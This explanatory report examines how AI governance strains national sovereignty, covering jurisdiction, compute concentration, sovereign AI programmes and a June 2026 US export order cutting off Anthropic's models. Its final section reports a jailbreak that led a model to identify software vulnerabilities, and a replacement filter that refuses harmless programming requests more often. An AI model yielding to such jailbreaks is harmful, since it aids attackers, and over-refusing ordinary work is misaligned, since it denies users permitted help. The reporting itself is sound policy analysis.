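# Why AI governance strains national sovereignty: cross-border models, industry influence and international coordination

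## What sovereignty means for AI, and why frontier models cross borders

AI governance covers the laws, standards, international agreements and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. States make most of the binding rules, each mainly for its own territory. But a few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models, and people almost everywhere use them. Most governments therefore have to govern systems they did not build and have no right to inspect.

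In a hypothetical case, a company in California trains a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions and write. The company runs the model in a data centre in Ireland. A software firm in India pays for access and builds the model into a medical-advice app. A patient in Kenya asks the app about a dose, gets a wrong answer and falls seriously ill. Of the four countries, Kenya has the strongest interest in preventing another such injury, but it has the least control over the model.

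### The chain from chip to harm

The AI supply chain begins with chips. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that US firms design most of the advanced AI chips and that factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. The US, Taiwanese and South Korean governments can impose export controls, which require a licence before the chips go abroad, while Kenya and India have no comparable power over the supply.

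Training is the long computation in which the model learns. The United States has authority over it both because the company is American and because the work happens on American soil. US lawmakers can require safety tests, demand records or forbid a training run. Foreign governments mostly know only what the company chooses to publish. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers keep to themselves much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that arose and the model's results on internal tests.

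Training produces a file of weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with the file and enough computing power (compute) can run the model. While a company keeps the file secret, its home state can control the file's export much as it controls the export of chips. If the company publishes the file, making the model an open-weight model, the state largely loses that control.

In the Kenyan case, the company keeps the weights and sells remote access. The app sends each question over the internet to the Irish data centre, which returns an answer. Ireland, and through it the European Union, has authority over the data centre because it is on Irish territory. The United States has indirect authority over the same machines through the American company that uses them. It can order that company to stop serving foreigners, and neither India nor Kenya can order the company to continue.

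India has firm authority over the product and can make the app's maker test it, warn users and pay for injuries. But the maker did not train the model and cannot inspect its inner workings. The maker can change the software around the model or switch suppliers, and an update by the Californian company may suddenly change how the app behaves.

The harm falls under Kenyan law, and a Kenyan court can hear the patient's claim, but the claim is harder to prove. Bengio and colleagues note that harms from AI are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users; in this case, only the user is in Kenya.

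### Legal authority and effective control

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines the core meaning of sovereignty as "supreme authority within a territory". Authority here means a right to command and be obeyed, which differs from the power to make someone do something. Sovereignty has an internal side, supremacy over everyone within the borders, and an external side, freedom from outside interference. By this definition, Kenya has lost no sovereignty, because no foreign government claims a right to write Kenyan law.

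Kenya lacks the practical ability to make its authority effective. Some accounts treat that ability as part of sovereignty. The political scientist Stephen Krasner counts a state's effective control at home as one of four kinds of sovereignty, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) applies these categories to AI. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) separates legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which depends on being able to see and direct the computing, network and energy systems. Sovereignty over AI thus consists of legal authority and effective control, and a state can lose much of its control while keeping all its legal authority.

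Lawyers make a similar distinction between prescriptive jurisdiction, the power to make rules for someone, and enforcement jurisdiction, the power to compel compliance. Under prescriptive jurisdiction, a state may regulate conduct on its territory, its own nationals abroad and some foreign conduct that threatens its security. Many states also regulate foreign conduct that causes harm at home. Claims therefore overlap, and customary international law has no rule for ranking them, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains. All four states in the Kenyan case could make rules about the same wrong answer.

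A state's power to enforce its laws mostly stops at its border. Kenyan police cannot search a server in Ireland or seize a bank account in California unless the other state agrees, but Kenya can act against anyone who does business on its soil. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, for example, regulators may require payment providers, hosting companies, search engines or app stores to withdraw their services from a platform that breaks the rules, according to the Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body. Kenya could do the same to the medical app, but the app's other users would then lose it too.

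The case of Clearview AI shows the gap between the two powers. Clearview, a US company, built a face-recognition database from photographs of people it collected from the web. In May 2022 the UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to comply. The two sides then argued for years over whether British law applied to the company at all. Clearview won before a first tribunal. The Upper Tribunal ruled largely for the regulator in October 2025 and gave Clearview permission to appeal again in December, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

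Italy's regulator fined Clearview €20 million in the same year. Three years later, the company had not paid and still held Italians' data, which it had been ordered to delete, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*. An Italian official was still working with US authorities to notify Clearview of the decision. Italy had applied its rule but could not collect the fine, though Clearview is probably a harder target than most, because a frontier developer with offices and paying customers in Europe has more to lose there.

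Governments sometimes try to close the gap by requiring companies to store data inside the country. Singh and Sengupta warn that such a rule does not stop a foreign company from accessing and managing the data, or end any dependence on foreign cloud services and pre-trained models. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) argues that a claim of jurisdiction has to specify how legal authority reaches the physical systems.

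### Which models, and which states

The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model", or GPAI model, for a model that can perform many distinct tasks and that other firms can build into many products. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models count as frontier changes as better ones appear.

Generality matters for sovereignty because hospitals, banks and schools in dozens of countries can all rely on the same model. Health and banking regulators who have never dealt with each other may depend on the same supplier, and a fault in its model can spread to every application built on it.

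A producer state hosts frontier developers, which in practice means the United States or China. Together they accounted for nearly nine in ten notable new models in 2024. A dependent state relies on frontier models built elsewhere, and some dependent states are rich and well armed. A middle power is a dependent state or bloc whose market or rule-making gives it some influence over how companies build or use models. The European Union is the clearest case, since developers want its customers and must follow its law to serve them.

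Producer states are not self-sufficient either. Singh and Sengupta observe that the United States gets critical minerals for chips from overseas partners, and that China relies on American semiconductor technology. Kenya's dependence differs because a cut-off could take away the model itself.

### Four reasons to act internationally

Much AI policy can stay national. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) use four factors to identify which issues should be handled internationally. They apply these factors to nine policy areas and find a stronger case for some, such as model evaluations, than for others, such as data privacy.

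Cross-border externalities are harms to people outside the country where the decision was made. Suppose a developer releases a model that makes it much easier to break into hospital computers. The developer's home country gets the jobs and tax revenue, while many of the hospitals are abroad. A government that counts only its own gains and losses will ask for too little caution. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds that AI development is itself transnational, which is another reason for rules that cross borders.

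Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where to base or run a business in order to avoid stricter rules. If one country requires outside testing before a model's release, a developer might train and launch the model from a neighbouring country that does not. *AI regulation* models this as a game in which a government regulates, companies either adapt their products or try to evade the rule, and the government then tolerates some evasion or extends its rules across borders. A government that expects companies to leave may not regulate in the first place.

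Governments also differ in their capacity to govern AI. A health ministry may have full legal power to ban an unsafe model but no staff who can test one. It may also lack the computers. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a "Compute Desert" of countries with no meaningful AI computing capacity. Such a ministry has to trust the developer or rely on another government's findings. Shared testing would help it, and also its neighbours if a weakly supervised system could harm them.

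Interoperability is the ability of different countries' rules to work together. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the EU's AI Act but may not fall into any special category elsewhere. Its maker must work out which duties apply in each market and may pay for several assessments of the same software. *Position* (2026) attributes this burden to the lack of common technical standards. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, lists among the remedies shared definitions, shared risk categories and mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's approach as good enough.

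### What coordination costs

Bengio and colleagues name the same four problems but also describe the costs of solving them jointly. Coordination constrains national sovereignty, reduces experimentation with different rules and can mean long negotiations among countries with different priorities and values. It can also leave governments less room to fit rules to their own culture, economy and institutions. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations and leaves open where coordination is needed and what form it should take.

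The loss of experimentation matters more in AI than in a settled field. Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence on how well current risk management practices work. If every country adopted the same untested rule, nobody could compare it with an alternative. Delay is also a problem, because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation already takes years within a single country.

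How much sovereignty a state would lose by joining an international AI agreement depends on how much control it already has. Kenya would give up some freedom to write rules that it can barely enforce against a Californian developer, and might receive test results and early warnings in return. Its effective control could therefore grow even as its legal authority shrank a little. A state that produces frontier models would give up freedom that it can use. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home if it chooses.

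### What "AI sovereignty" means

Politicians, companies and researchers use "AI sovereignty" for several different aims. In June 2026 Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held a workshop on the subject. The resulting memo, Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, calls the term "politically potent but analytically ambiguous". It finds that few governments seek self-sufficiency, which most observers think is unfeasible. Most governments want to manage their dependence and get AI that suits local languages and needs. The memo suggests the term "AI agency" instead, meaning a country's ability to carry out choices in line with its national interests.

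*AI Sovereignty* (2026) instead measures sovereignty by how far a nation independently controls its AI technologies. A country that rents foreign models from several competing suppliers would score poorly on that measure, but it might still have considerable agency because it could switch suppliers. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, defines sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and treats technical and scientific ability as at least as important as formal regulatory power.

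Singh and Sengupta turn the idea into an index:

*S* = *w*₁*D* + *w*₂*C* + *w*₃*M* + *w*₄*N*

*D*, *C*, *M* and *N* are a country's capacities, each between 0 and 1, in data, compute, models and norms (the fit with local languages and values). The weights *w* add up to 1 and reflect the government's priorities. If a country scores 0.8 each on data and norms and 0.2 each on compute and models, a government that gives data and norms weights of 0.4 each and compute and models 0.1 each gets a sovereignty score of 0.68. With the weights swapped, the same country scores 0.32. Two ministers who agree on the facts could therefore disagree about whether their country is sovereign because they have different priorities.

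Yew and colleagues use Krasner's categories to sort states' aims by what each state wants to protect. A rule that keeps data inside the country protects control over what crosses the border. A national computing programme supports effective control at home. South Korea pushed for its own language models partly to keep outsiders from defining the nation, after OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, contrary to Seoul's position. Singapore and Rwanda wrote an AI playbook for small states to seek recognition through a coalition.

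The workshop memo also notes that in many middle powers and emerging economies, the worry is dependence, market concentration and political subordination. Cyberattacks, biological threats and AI agents outside human control have not been central. When the US government blocked access to Fable, a model from the American developer Anthropic, it drew attention to dangerous capabilities, but the main reaction abroad was alarm that Washington held a "kill switch". The harms most likely to cross borders, and so to need joint rules, are some of the least prominent in the sovereignty debate. According to the memo, this could change once powerful models spread more widely.

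Yew and colleagues describe firms that sell "sovereign" clouds, language models and data centres to governments, and warn that these firms may come to define sovereignty on their own terms. A government that buys such a system may have a data centre on its own soil but still rely on a foreign firm for the chips, the updates and the model.

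## Why most states depend on models built elsewhere

### How concentrated frontier AI is

About 90 percent of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI is in the United States and China, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. When CNAS first published the index in April 2026, all fifty of the top-ranked models came from these two countries, as Woodward and Rogoyski note in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). In its August update, CNAS describes the two countries' share of top-ranked models as "virtually all".

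CNAS takes both shares from other sources, citing LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and spending. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the combined performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China 15 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that Epoch AI's Chinese data cover only verified systems, so they are a lower bound.

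Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a newer estimate that uses customs records to track chips, puts 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves 18 percent for some 190 other countries, which is more than the older data suggest but still very little. The location of the chips also understates American control. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including machines in other countries.

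### What it costs to compete

Training frontier language models is getting more expensive because the computing they need is growing faster than the computing a dollar buys. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train these models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives a cost that grows about 3.4 times a year, close to the 3.5 that Epoch AI reports.

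*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates slower growth over a longer period, with training costs multiplying by 2.4 a year since 2016 and a plausible range of 2.0 to 3.1. At 2.4 times a year, the cost of a $100 million training run would rise to $580 million after two years, compared with $1.2 billion at 3.5 times a year.

The current rate is less certain than these figures suggest. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's own database to show that the record cost of a training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. That is only about a doubling each year. Developers disclose little about their newest models, so the chart may miss the costliest runs. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027.

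A developer needs a cluster of AI chips to train a model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs a power supply of 130 to 180 megawatts. The largest sites are much bigger. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. With the construction cost spread over the life of the equipment, Epoch AI puts the total at about $8.5 billion a year, or about $13 billion if the chips last only three years.

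Europe's expensive electricity would add little to the total cost of an AI data centre. On Epoch AI's assumptions, a one-gigawatt centre would use about $0.6 billion of electricity a year at American industrial prices. European industry pays roughly double, which would raise the total yearly cost by only about 7 percent. Finding enough power is a bigger problem. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts of demand would take up around 25 percent of generating capacity in Japan, 50 percent in France and 90 percent in the UK. Those countries could still host a few gigawatt-scale sites.

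Woodward and Rogoyski put research staff at a quarter to half of the cost of developing a model. They doubt that a country without such researchers could hire enough of them, or that money alone could buy the know-how that the leading companies have built up. A gigawatt-scale data centre also takes about two years to build. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, a frontier training run will need 25 times as much compute when the centre opens as it did when construction began.

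Few public budgets come close to this scale. Singh and Sengupta put India's national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, at about $1.14 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI, which is equivalent to the whole Indian programme about every eleven days.

### Why waiting for lower prices is not enough

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on standard AI tests falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. They attribute about a threefold yearly drop to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. But the price of running the newest models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models are getting bigger and do more reasoning before they answer.

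Most of the fall in prices comes from new models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with three models released in turn at similar prices, each twice as capable as the last, so that the price per unit of capability halves each time without any seller cutting a price. In the actual market, the posted price of the same model fell only about 7 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the price of a fixed level of quality fell 71 percent a year between February 2024 and October 2026, while the prices of existing versions fell 14 percent. Weighted by use, the prices of those versions rose about 11 percent.

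A state that depends on models built elsewhere gets cheaper AI mainly by switching to newer models, most of them foreign. A ministry that keeps using one supplier's old model saves much less.

Training is also getting cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. By their account, a developer in 2026 could spend less than $10 million to reproduce a model that cost tens of millions to train three years earlier.

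Suppose a government has a constant training budget equal to a third of the cost of this year's frontier run, while the leading developers spend 3.5 times as much each year as the year before. After two years, the government's budget will cover about one thirty-seventh of a frontier run. Its models will still improve as chips and algorithms do, but these improvements cannot close the gap because the leading developers get them too. The gap will be wider if the developers keep their best methods secret.

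The leaders' spending may not keep growing at this rate. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so training runs that grow fivefold a year would eventually use up the supply. Woodward and Rogoyski also expect shortages of power, capital and data to slow growth. A slowdown would make catching up easier, but a latecomer would still need billions of dollars.

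How much the lag matters depends on the use. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model well below the frontier, to translate confidential documents. It does this better than Llama Scout, a model from the American company Meta, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Those translations would be just as good if a better foreign model came out. In cyber defence, however, how well a model protects against attacks also depends on how good the attacker's model is. Woodward and Rogoyski think older models are good enough for much routine work, such as sorting security logs and reviewing code, but that a lasting gap would favour attackers with better models.

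### What national programmes build and what they import

By June 2026, CNAS was tracking 184 "sovereign AI" projects in 67 countries and the European Union. Of these, 59 percent were for infrastructure such as data centres, 32 percent for models and 9 percent for data.

CNAS's methodology paper, *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), excludes the United States and China. To be counted, a project must have documented government support, an explicit national interest and a substantial public contribution. Where a budget is public, the minimum is $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models or data. Buying ready-made access to a commercial model does not count, but a project that a government has announced and not yet built can count.

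Investment is also concentrated. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 percent. These totals mix announced plans with money already spent, so they do not reliably show how much capacity is working. The table uses Woodward and Rogoyski's mid-2026 comparison, with Singh and Sengupta's budget figure for India.

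| Country or bloc | What it builds | What it still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Falcon open-weight models; a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus; about $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024 | US chips, on terms that also limit cooperation with China |
| Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN, a state-backed company with over $100 billion in planned investment, a target of 2,200 megawatts of data centres and Arabic-language models | US technology, under US rules |
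| EU | Four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each; a target of €200 billion in investment | AI chips |
| India | The $1.14 billion IndiaAI Mission; Sarvam models for Indian languages; digital public services | Chips and capital, including UAE finance for a supercomputer |
| Japan | Selected domestic models and compute as a fallback | Inputs from global supply chains |
| Kenya | A data-centre campus that runs on geothermal power | Partners, hardware and software platforms |

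In the April edition of the CNAS index, about 70 percent of projects had at least one foreign partner. The share fell to 63 percent in the August update, and four-fifths of the projects with foreign partners involved an American company. CNAS counts any supplier of a critical input as a partner, even without a formal partnership. Nvidia, the American chip designer, supplies 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

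The fall from 70 to 63 percent may reflect less disclosure as well as more independence, because CNAS can count only the partners it can identify. Its entry for 1HealthAI, a planned Spanish supercomputer for health research, names only Spanish and EU partners and lists the chip type as "not specified", but the chips will almost certainly be foreign. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

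### Whether a national programme restores control

Governments often present these projects as a way to regain sovereignty, but CNAS argues that a national data centre built to escape American cloud companies only moves the dependence to another layer of American technology. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) makes a similar argument about the US offer to help other countries build sovereign AI. The partner country decides how to configure and use the systems, but the underlying chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American or under American control.

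Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion sovereign AI cloud uses more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and keeps sensitive government data inside the emirate, but the American company Oracle operates it. Chatham House notes that the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel US-headquartered companies to provide access to data. Oracle could therefore receive such an order even though the machines are in Abu Dhabi.

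South Korea has more control over A.X K1, a model released under a government programme. A group of companies led by SK Telecom trained it from scratch on chips SK Telecom had bought, and published the weights under a licence that allows commercial use. The chips were Nvidia's, so South Korea still depends on American hardware. But if the United States stopped selling chips to South Korea, SK Telecom could keep running the model on the machines it already has.

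A foreign supplier can end remote access in a day, as the US government showed in June 2026. An export ban on chips works more slowly, because installed chips keep running and the damage builds up over years as they age. A state that depends on foreign hardware instead of remote access therefore has more time to respond if a local organisation operates the data centre, but much less if a foreign company does.

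A.X K1 also shows how far behind the frontier such a model is in scale. Its main training phase took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 chips. A cluster of 100,000 of the same chips could in principle do that work in little more than a day.

Models that countries train from scratch now make up about 40 percent of the model projects in the index. All of them lag far behind the frontier, according to CNAS. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But parameter count alone can be a misleading measure of capability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a model that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

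Most other countries adapt a foreign open-weight model to their own languages and needs. Of the 25 projects that disclose their base model, 14 use Meta's Llama. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 but now appear in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and Kazakhstan. A government can keep running weights it has already downloaded, but it cannot make the foreign developer publish the next version.

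### The kinds of control that a smaller state can buy

Woodward and Rogoyski describe four kinds of control that states with little AI capacity can achieve. They give rough, order-of-magnitude estimates of what each would cost.

The most expensive step is building the capacity to run models at home, on domestically controlled infrastructure, for sensitive government work and critical services such as power and water. This protects against the loss of a foreign service, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate its cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller steps cost less. For example, the University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for shared AI computing and aims to serve some 300 researchers and other users within three years.

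Control over data depends mostly on law and institutions. A state can decide who may use its health records for training and give its regulators the power to audit AI systems in use. The cost is modest, but the auditors need enough technical skill to understand what they find.

Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million and helps speakers of languages that global companies neglect. But the adapted model keeps most of the strengths and faults of its base model, and it will fall behind unless someone updates it.

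Employing evaluators and other skilled staff costs tens of millions of dollars a year. They can tell a health ministry whether a model gives safe answers in Swahili before hospitals rely on it. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability a week after the model's release. Evaluators can also test a foreign company's closed model, but they will learn little about its training unless the company cooperates.

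Singh and Sengupta's planning model is a way to divide a budget between such purposes. In data, compute and norms, spending *x* produces a capacity of 1 − *e*^(−*ax*), where *a* measures how well the country turns money into capacity. If *x* is in billions of dollars and *a* is 1, the first billion raises capacity from 0 to 0.63, and the second only to 0.86. Capacity in models also gets a bonus of *θDC*, where *D* and *C* are the capacities in data and compute and *θ* is the strength of the link between them. With *D* at 0.8, *C* at 0.2 and *θ* at 0.5, the bonus is 0.08, and doubling *C* would raise it to 0.16.

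The government should divide its spending so that an extra dollar adds equally to sovereignty in each area. Because returns diminish, this usually favours spreading the money across areas rather than putting it all into one prestigious model. But the formula treats capacity as a one-time purchase. The frontier moves every year, so a score of 0.63 in compute would soon fall without new spending.

Recent policy advice also favours selective investment. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) recommends that countries decide for each layer what to build and where to rely on trusted partners. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can preserve meaningful agency together, although none can match American or Chinese capabilities alone.

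### Building a frontier model together

In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that middle powers build frontier models jointly. A small group of countries would pool compute, energy, talent and data, share the costs and the main decisions, and admit more members once the arrangement worked. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, while others contributed more computing power or specialised data. Every member would have guaranteed access to the models.

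Members, unlike customers of a foreign company, would also have a say in how developers train and test the models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey think a partnership of democracies might put more weight on trustworthiness than competing companies do, though they concede that it would not automatically favour safety.

Until recently, developers had to train a frontier model on chips in one place, which took more power than any single European site can supply. Distributed training lets data centres in different countries work on the same training run, but nobody has yet demonstrated its newer techniques at the scale of the largest models.

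Distributed training also doesn't increase the number of chips. Europe has roughly a tenth of the operational AI compute of the United States, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect the gap to remain substantial through 2030. If the EU opened and linked five gigafactories, they would have about 500,000 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski count some 550,000 already at a single American site, Colossus 2 in Memphis. The partnership would still have to buy chips from American designers, so the US government could limit its growth through export controls.

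Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey do not estimate the partnership's cost, but Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate. If ten members split the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre equally, each would pay $3.8 billion up front, before research salaries. Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, and matching that would cost each member about $4 billion a year. A partnership with fewer customers than Anthropic could spend less, but Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold each year.

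Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Europe funded the Galileo navigation satellites, despite its alliance with Washington, because the United States could deny others the use of GPS in a crisis. Russia and China built or revived their own systems, and the combined cost was tens of billions of dollars. Galileo suggests that allies will pay for independence together. But a frontier model needs a larger successor almost at once, whereas a navigation system stays useful for many years. Partners building a frontier model together would have to keep agreeing on bigger budgets, and a member that hosted much of the computing could obstruct the others.

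Chatham House describes cheaper ways to secure access. A middle power can align itself fully with the United States or China in return for guaranteed access, or offer a frontier company specialised capabilities in exchange for a long-term contract. A country that aligns itself this way gives up some freedom in foreign policy, and a contract with a company does not bind the government that licenses the company's exports.

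## When the producer state cuts off access: the June 2026 export order

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing its two newest models to foreign nationals. Within hours the company switched off both models worldwide, and its foreign customers' contracts did not protect them.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

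On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied everywhere, including to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

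Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that users registered with little more than an email address and a form, and that anyone can disguise their location with cheap software. An American user could also have passed the model's answers to a foreigner.

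Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos. The list held more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, but Fable remained blocked. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide from 1 July. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that on 30 June the company was still arranging with the government to restore Mythos to its foreign partners.

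*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three promises the company made in return: to look actively for security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

Washington restricted a second company's model without an export order. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners, at the US government's request. A foreign government that had switched from Anthropic to OpenAI two weeks earlier would have had to wait for that model too.

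### The two accounts of the safeguard problem

The trouble began with a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found one that led Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. The government and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was and what happened before the letter.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Lutnick's letter adds officials' fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the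 models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. In one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model that Anthropic later tested could do the same. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Anthropic complained that it received a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details. US officials had helped test Fable before its launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that they had approved its release.

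Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to play the problem down. Some of it is still awkward for the government. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the order and found both extraordinarily strong. But the safeguards did have a gap, which Anthropic trained a new filter to close. The filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also refuses harmless requests more often in everyday programming, so a settlement between Anthropic and the US government changed how Fable works for users in every country.

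Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Some observers suspected that the June order was further punishment, especially because the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking capabilities. Whether or not they were right, foreign customers lost access to the models because of a dispute they had no part in.

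### How the order worked in law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through regulations. BIS usually publishes a rule that covers every exporter, but it can instead send a single company a private "is informed" letter that requires a licence for a particular export, effective immediately.

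BIS has used such letters for years, mostly for chips. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received them in 2025 about products for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, since earlier letters concerned specific trading partners.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second is a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation fits the stated fear, but it does not fit an order that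 also barred civilians in countries such as Canada.

The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule does not apply to permanent residents.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned the process on 18 June in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice steps that the act attaches to the interim power, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

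### Whether using a model is an export

In the hypothetical Kenyan case, the Indian app maker sends a question to the Californian company's model and gets an answer, but never receives the model itself. Whether the Californian company has exported anything depends on what counts as the controlled item. Rozenshtein considers the weights, the outputs and access to the model.

Model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's weights stay on the servers that run its models, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign employees, not ordinary users. Some of those employees might be best able to fix the safeguards.

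A model's outputs could also count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item. If Fable wrote instructions for operating controlled hacking tools, those instructions might need a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises two objections. The first is that Lutnick's letter named the models but did not name any kind of output, or any controlled item that an output would help someone use. The second is that BIS has said potential access to technology is not a release, and an answer Fable has not yet written is at most potential access.

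To justify cutting off every foreign user, Commerce needed access itself to count as an export. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the BIS website in June.

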